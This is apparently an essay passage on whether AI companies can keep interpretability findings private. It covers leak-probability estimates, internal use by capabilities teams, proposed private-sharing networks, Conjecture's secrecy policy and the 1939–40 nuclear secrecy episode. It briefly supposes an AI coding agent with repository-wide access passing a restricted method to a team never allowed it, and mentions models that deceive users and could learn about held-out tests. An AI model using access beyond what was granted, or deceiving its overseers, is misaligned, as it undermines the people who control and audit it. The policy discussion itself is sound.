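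Contracts only partly protect a private finding. In *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk describe disputes in which AI companies accused staff of taking secrets in their final days and moving straight to a competitor. These are only allegations, and the three are lawyers who advise companies on such cases. A company can at least sue over copied files. But *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that non-disclosure agreements and trade secret law do not stop people from taking general methods and insights with them when they leave.

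An interpretability researcher who understands how a model stores its features takes that knowledge with her when she changes jobs, even if she copies nothing. She will design experiments differently because of it, and neither company may be able to tell which ideas came from where.

### How fast ideas have spread

In *How useful is the information you get* (2026), Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guessed that working inside a leading AI company would tell him about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Company staff he asked gave similar answers, though he would like someone to do a proper survey. He already hears a lot, because researchers occasionally tell him things that sound like leaks of important secrets, and friends at one company often have good gossip about another.

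Individual secrets have lasted longer than 2.5 months. Shlegeris estimates that OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months, from November 2023, when the project was known as Q*, to its release in September 2024. The press reported the name almost immediately, but not the method. DeepSeek described its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, four months after o1's release. Seeing a working product probably helped DeepSeek, although it may have started work before o1's release.

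DeepMind was much less successful at keeping its Chinchilla results secret. Shlegeris writes that people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the results before DeepMind published them. He does not say whether they worked out the results themselves or heard about them. Either way, the delay in publishing kept the results from outsiders but not from DeepMind's main competitors.

Sparse autoencoders are the closest example from interpretability. Amodei writes that Anthropic discovered their use "in parallel with others", and researchers at Conjecture were working on them in 2022, a year before Anthropic's announcement. If Anthropic had said nothing, others would almost certainly have published the method.

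Even a secret that nobody else discovers can lose its importance. RAND cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, ordinary progress would take about 27 months to match a method that trains a model with a tenth of the computing power. The secret would then have little value left if it removes the same waste as the public methods, but if it removes a different kind, its holder can combine them and stay ahead.

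### Estimating the leak probability

These cases are too few to measure *p*, but a calculation with invented figures can show how much of it a team controls. Suppose each person who knows a finding has a 2% chance per year of passing it to a competitor, by talking or changing jobs, and competitors have a 15% chance per year of discovering it themselves. Theft would add to the risk.

| People who know | Out within one year | Added by the team | Out within two years | Added by the team |
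|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (work never done) | 15% | – | 28% | – |
| 4 | 22% | 7 points | 39% | 11 points |
| 10 | 31% | 16 points | 52% | 24 points |
| 30 | 54% | 39 points | 79% | 51 points |

In the simple model's main example, private research is worth doing only if the team adds less than 25 percentage points to the chance that the finding gets out. A team of ten stays just under that limit for two years, while a team of thirty exceeds it within the first year.

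A company that builds a broad insight into its main models will struggle to restrict it to ten people. Given what happened with Chinchilla and o1, such an insight will probably reach at least one competitor within two years, which puts *p* above one half. The exact version of a deception detector is much easier to keep private, because only a few auditors need it, competitors have little use for it, and nobody else is likely to arrive at the same examples and threshold by chance. So premise 4 is most plausible for held-out tests and least plausible for the general insights into how networks compute that worried Soares and Bushnaq.

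### The capabilities team in the same building

When a company withholds a finding, its own capabilities researchers may still be able to use it. In the 2023 dispute on LessWrong over Anthropic's interpretability team, the commenter who suspected pressure to help capabilities work later explained that they meant researchers' desire to do work that excites their colleagues, not orders or targets. At an AI company, the commenter said, the most exciting work tends to be directly connected to improving models. They guessed that this pressure was substantial but not the main one.

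Their opponent meant formal control, such as managers choosing research topics for their effect on capabilities, and doubted that this happened. Another participant thought the team would be delighted to make networks easier to understand without making them smarter, but was sure that Anthropic, given its competition with OpenAI, also valued such basic research for its potential to improve capabilities. These positions are compatible, since a team can choose its own topics while the company uses the results.

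In 2025 Amodei confirmed the commercial motive when he wrote that Anthropic would try to gain a "unique advantage" from interpretability, and that competitors who didn't want this should invest more in it themselves. He was trying to get the whole industry to do more of this work, and selling explanations to mortgage lenders is different from building a stronger model. But a company that plans to profit from interpretability has a reason to share its findings with product teams, which makes internal use and leaks more likely.

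In the main example of the simple model, internal-use harm *i* is 0.5 and release harm is 10. Suppose that the 10 comes from four competitors, each doing 2.5 units of harm, and that the holder uses the finding just as they would. Then *i* is 2.5, and even if the finding never leaks, the value of private research is 3 − 2.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the project is not worth doing.

The case for private research at an AI company therefore depends on the company using its findings more cautiously than its competitors would, or building less dangerous models. Casper's view that it seems good to help more risk-averse developers compete supports the second possibility, but any company can believe it is more careful than its competitors.

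Casper's other condition is that people who do risky work should have no stake in the profits. Many staff at AI companies wouldn't meet it, because they often own shares in their employer. Academics and government evaluators could meet it more easily, but they usually can't inspect the most capable models, and a private finding has little safety value without a model to apply it to. The UK AI Security Institute's work with Anthropic partly solves this by giving evaluators who don't profit from the model some access to it.

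A company could also share a finding with its auditing team but not its capabilities staff. This would lower *i*, but probably also the private value *v*. If auditors discover that a model deceives users, someone has to change its training, and the people who can do that often also work on making the model more capable.

### AI agents as internal readers

A list of the people who know a finding may leave out AI agents that also have access to it. As of 2026, these agents do part of the research at the leading laboratories, which requires them to read internal code and documents. One example is the Claude-based investigator in Anthropic's audit of Opus 5.

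Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal tools such as coding assistants might reveal restricted information to staff who aren't allowed to see it. Suppose an interpretability team stores a way of reading superposed features in the company's code repository. A capabilities team then asks an agent with access to the whole repository to make training cheaper, and the agent applies the method, giving that team a finding nobody decided to share.

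A company could keep an agent from revealing a private finding to people without access by giving the agent only the access rights of the person using it. It would also need to keep the finding out of the training data for later models, since access rights don't restrict what a model has already learned. This matters most for held-out tests, because the agent that reads about a test may be a version of the model being tested.

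The balance between leaks and internal use may also shift. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use and 20% expected public release. Some pointed to opposing pressures, including insiders who leak milestones and a culture of boasting. Shlegeris thinks that if one company's AI systems speed up its research enough to put it well ahead, it will have less reason to release them and gossip may dry up. In that case, *p* would fall, and *i* would rise at the same time because the company could turn a finding into a better model faster.

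### Arrangements for sharing in private

Soares did not explain who would admit new members to his network or what would happen to someone who broke its promise. Bushnaq's proposals for vetting and non-disclosure agreements would partly answer both questions. The commenter under *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* who suggested going "dark" also wanted a forum off the public internet and hoped someone would start trial runs immediately.

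In 2022, an independent researcher tried to interest people in a similar idea, a shared platform whose organisers would give each researcher access to different material and put people in touch when their work overlapped. The proposal included no protection against kidnappers, on the grounds that a competitor could far more easily hire someone senior. One worry was that companies might regard researchers who had read the material as legally tainted, which could discourage researchers from joining.

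The researcher then consulted about a dozen people in the field. They said it might be useful if it took off, but it did not solve a problem any of them had, and none was enthusiastic about running it. The researcher also expected staff at large organisations to post only what they would have published openly anyway.

Another researcher suggested a simpler version in early 2023. Members would share a single private workspace, run by one or more safety laboratories, and sign agreements covering secrecy, competing work and publication. They would get access but no salary. Organisers would not have to decide who reads what, but the researcher acknowledged that few people might want to join, since academics need to publish. It was also unclear how to vet members, and one suggestion was to rely on checks that grant-makers had already made. A commenter under *publishing alignment research and exfohazards*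 worried about the social effects of an explicit community-wide list of trusted people, which would also identify everyone the community did not trust.

| Arrangement | Newcomers | Breaches | Tried? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares's network | Promise not to use findings for capabilities | No stated penalty | No known trial |
| Bushnaq's agreements | Vetting, or trust | Legal action, or loss of reputation | Proposed as a general practice |
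| Shared platform, 2022 | Organisers decide what each person can read | Confidentiality contracts | Author found nobody keen to run it |
| Private workspace, 2023 | Sign agreements; vetting unsettled | Legal agreements | No known trial |
| Conjecture's policy, 2022 | Project members can object; coordinator decides | Dismissal if deliberate | Adopted inside one company |

Conjecture's policy is the most detailed of these, and the company adopted it. Anyone on a secret project can propose a new member. The project leader discusses the proposal, the other members can object, and the infohazard coordinator, initially the chief executive Connor Leahy, has the final say. People who leave a project are kept on a separate list, because they still know the secret.

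Staff and interns sign non-disclosure agreements, and anyone who leaks deliberately loses their job, including senior leaders. Conjecture treats accidental leaks differently and wants people to report them quickly. An employee who lets something slip should tell the project leader and coordinator before going back to the person who heard it. Conjecture also recognises that secrecy can be lonely and that stressed or isolated people are more likely to talk, so it suggests that a trusted person might know the outline of a project to offer emotional support.

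The policy aims to prevent accidental leaks and does not claim to resist spies. Dismissal may deter a leak, but it can't undo one, and it leaves someone who knows the company's secrets looking for another job. Between organisations, Conjecture relied on the threat that a leaker would lose the trust of a small field, which matters less to someone leaving that field for a well-paid capabilities job.

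Secrecy also made Conjecture harder to hold to account. Critics pointed out that only the chief executive could see every project, so staff might not know whether the company as a whole was speeding up AI capabilities. By 2023, many people had expressed support for the policy, but Conjecture said no other organisation had publicly committed to a similar one. Several of its interpretability researchers left after the company changed direction, taking their knowledge with them, and outsiders can't tell how well the secrets have been kept.

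It may be more realistic for competitors to share safety findings through an industry body. *On Closed Door AI Safety Research*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, suggests the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include leading AI companies, because the companies' lawyers might let them share a finding with competitors but not with the public. Its author later admitted that they had not checked how effective the forum was. Sharing this way would also give findings to the companies that Soares's network was meant to keep them from, unless the members promised not to use them for capabilities.

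### Szilard, Joliot and the graphite measurement

Nuclear physicists faced a similar choice in 1939. In January, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published evidence that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. If each split released more neutrons, a chain reaction might be possible, and perhaps a bomb. On 2 February Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York who had fled the Nazis, wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris to raise the possibility of keeping such results private. Joliot's team published its evidence for the extra neutrons in March.

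Szilard and other émigrés tried again by cable, proposing that authors send papers to journals, which would record the date and delay publication so that nobody lost credit. British physicists were receptive, but Joliot refused, as Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a Secret* (1976). News had already reached the press, and he doubted that every laboratory would keep quiet. On 22 April his team published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission released, and American physicists published too. That same month, physicists in Göttingen and Hamburg alerted the German authorities to the possible uses of uranium.

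Secrecy worked better in 1940. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. At Columbia University, Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that pure graphite absorbed very few, so it was a promising and fairly cheap choice. Szilard asked them not to publish. Fermi thought this was absurd but gave way when George Pegram, the university's senior physicist, supported Szilard. In 1941 Walther Bothe, in Heidelberg, measured a much higher absorption, probably because of impurities. The German project relied on heavy water, which was scarce and came mainly from one plant in Norway.

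Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986) gives the best-known account, in which Columbia's silence left Bothe's mistake uncorrected and helped hold Germany back. Mark Walker's *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989) treats the secret as much less important. Other German measurements had shown that impurities were the problem, and army officials knew that purer graphite might work, but they considered it too expensive and expected to get enough heavy water. In early 1942 the army also concluded that nuclear weapons would not decide the war, so it did not pay for a project on the American scale. If Walker is right, publication might have made German physicists more confident in graphite without giving them a bomb.

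The secrecy depended on unusual conditions. Few laboratories could do the work, and a handful of journals published most of it. In 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American editors to send sensitive papers to a committee, which could hold them back until after the war. Most of the scientists feared the same enemy, and the war made it practically impossible for someone at Columbia to take a job in Germany. The government soon took over the work and enforced secrecy by law. Even so, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed in 1942 that papers on fission had disappeared from American journals and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. Soviet spies also obtained much of the secret research.

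Few of these conditions apply to interpretability. Anyone can post a paper online, so a committee of editors could not stop an author from publishing, and one refusal could defeat an agreement, as Joliot's did. Researchers move between competing companies every month, and they disagree about whether there is a danger comparable to a German bomb. Delayed credit would be easier to copy, because a trusted body could record the date of a withheld finding and publish the finding later. That would remove one reason to publish early, though not the commercial reasons.

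Keeping the Columbia finding secret also did nothing to limit how the people who knew it used it. In December 1942 Fermi's team started the first reactor, built with graphite, and the United States later made the bombs it dropped on Japan. In July 1945 Szilard organised a petition by scientists against using the bombs before Japan had received detailed terms and a chance to surrender, but it had no effect.
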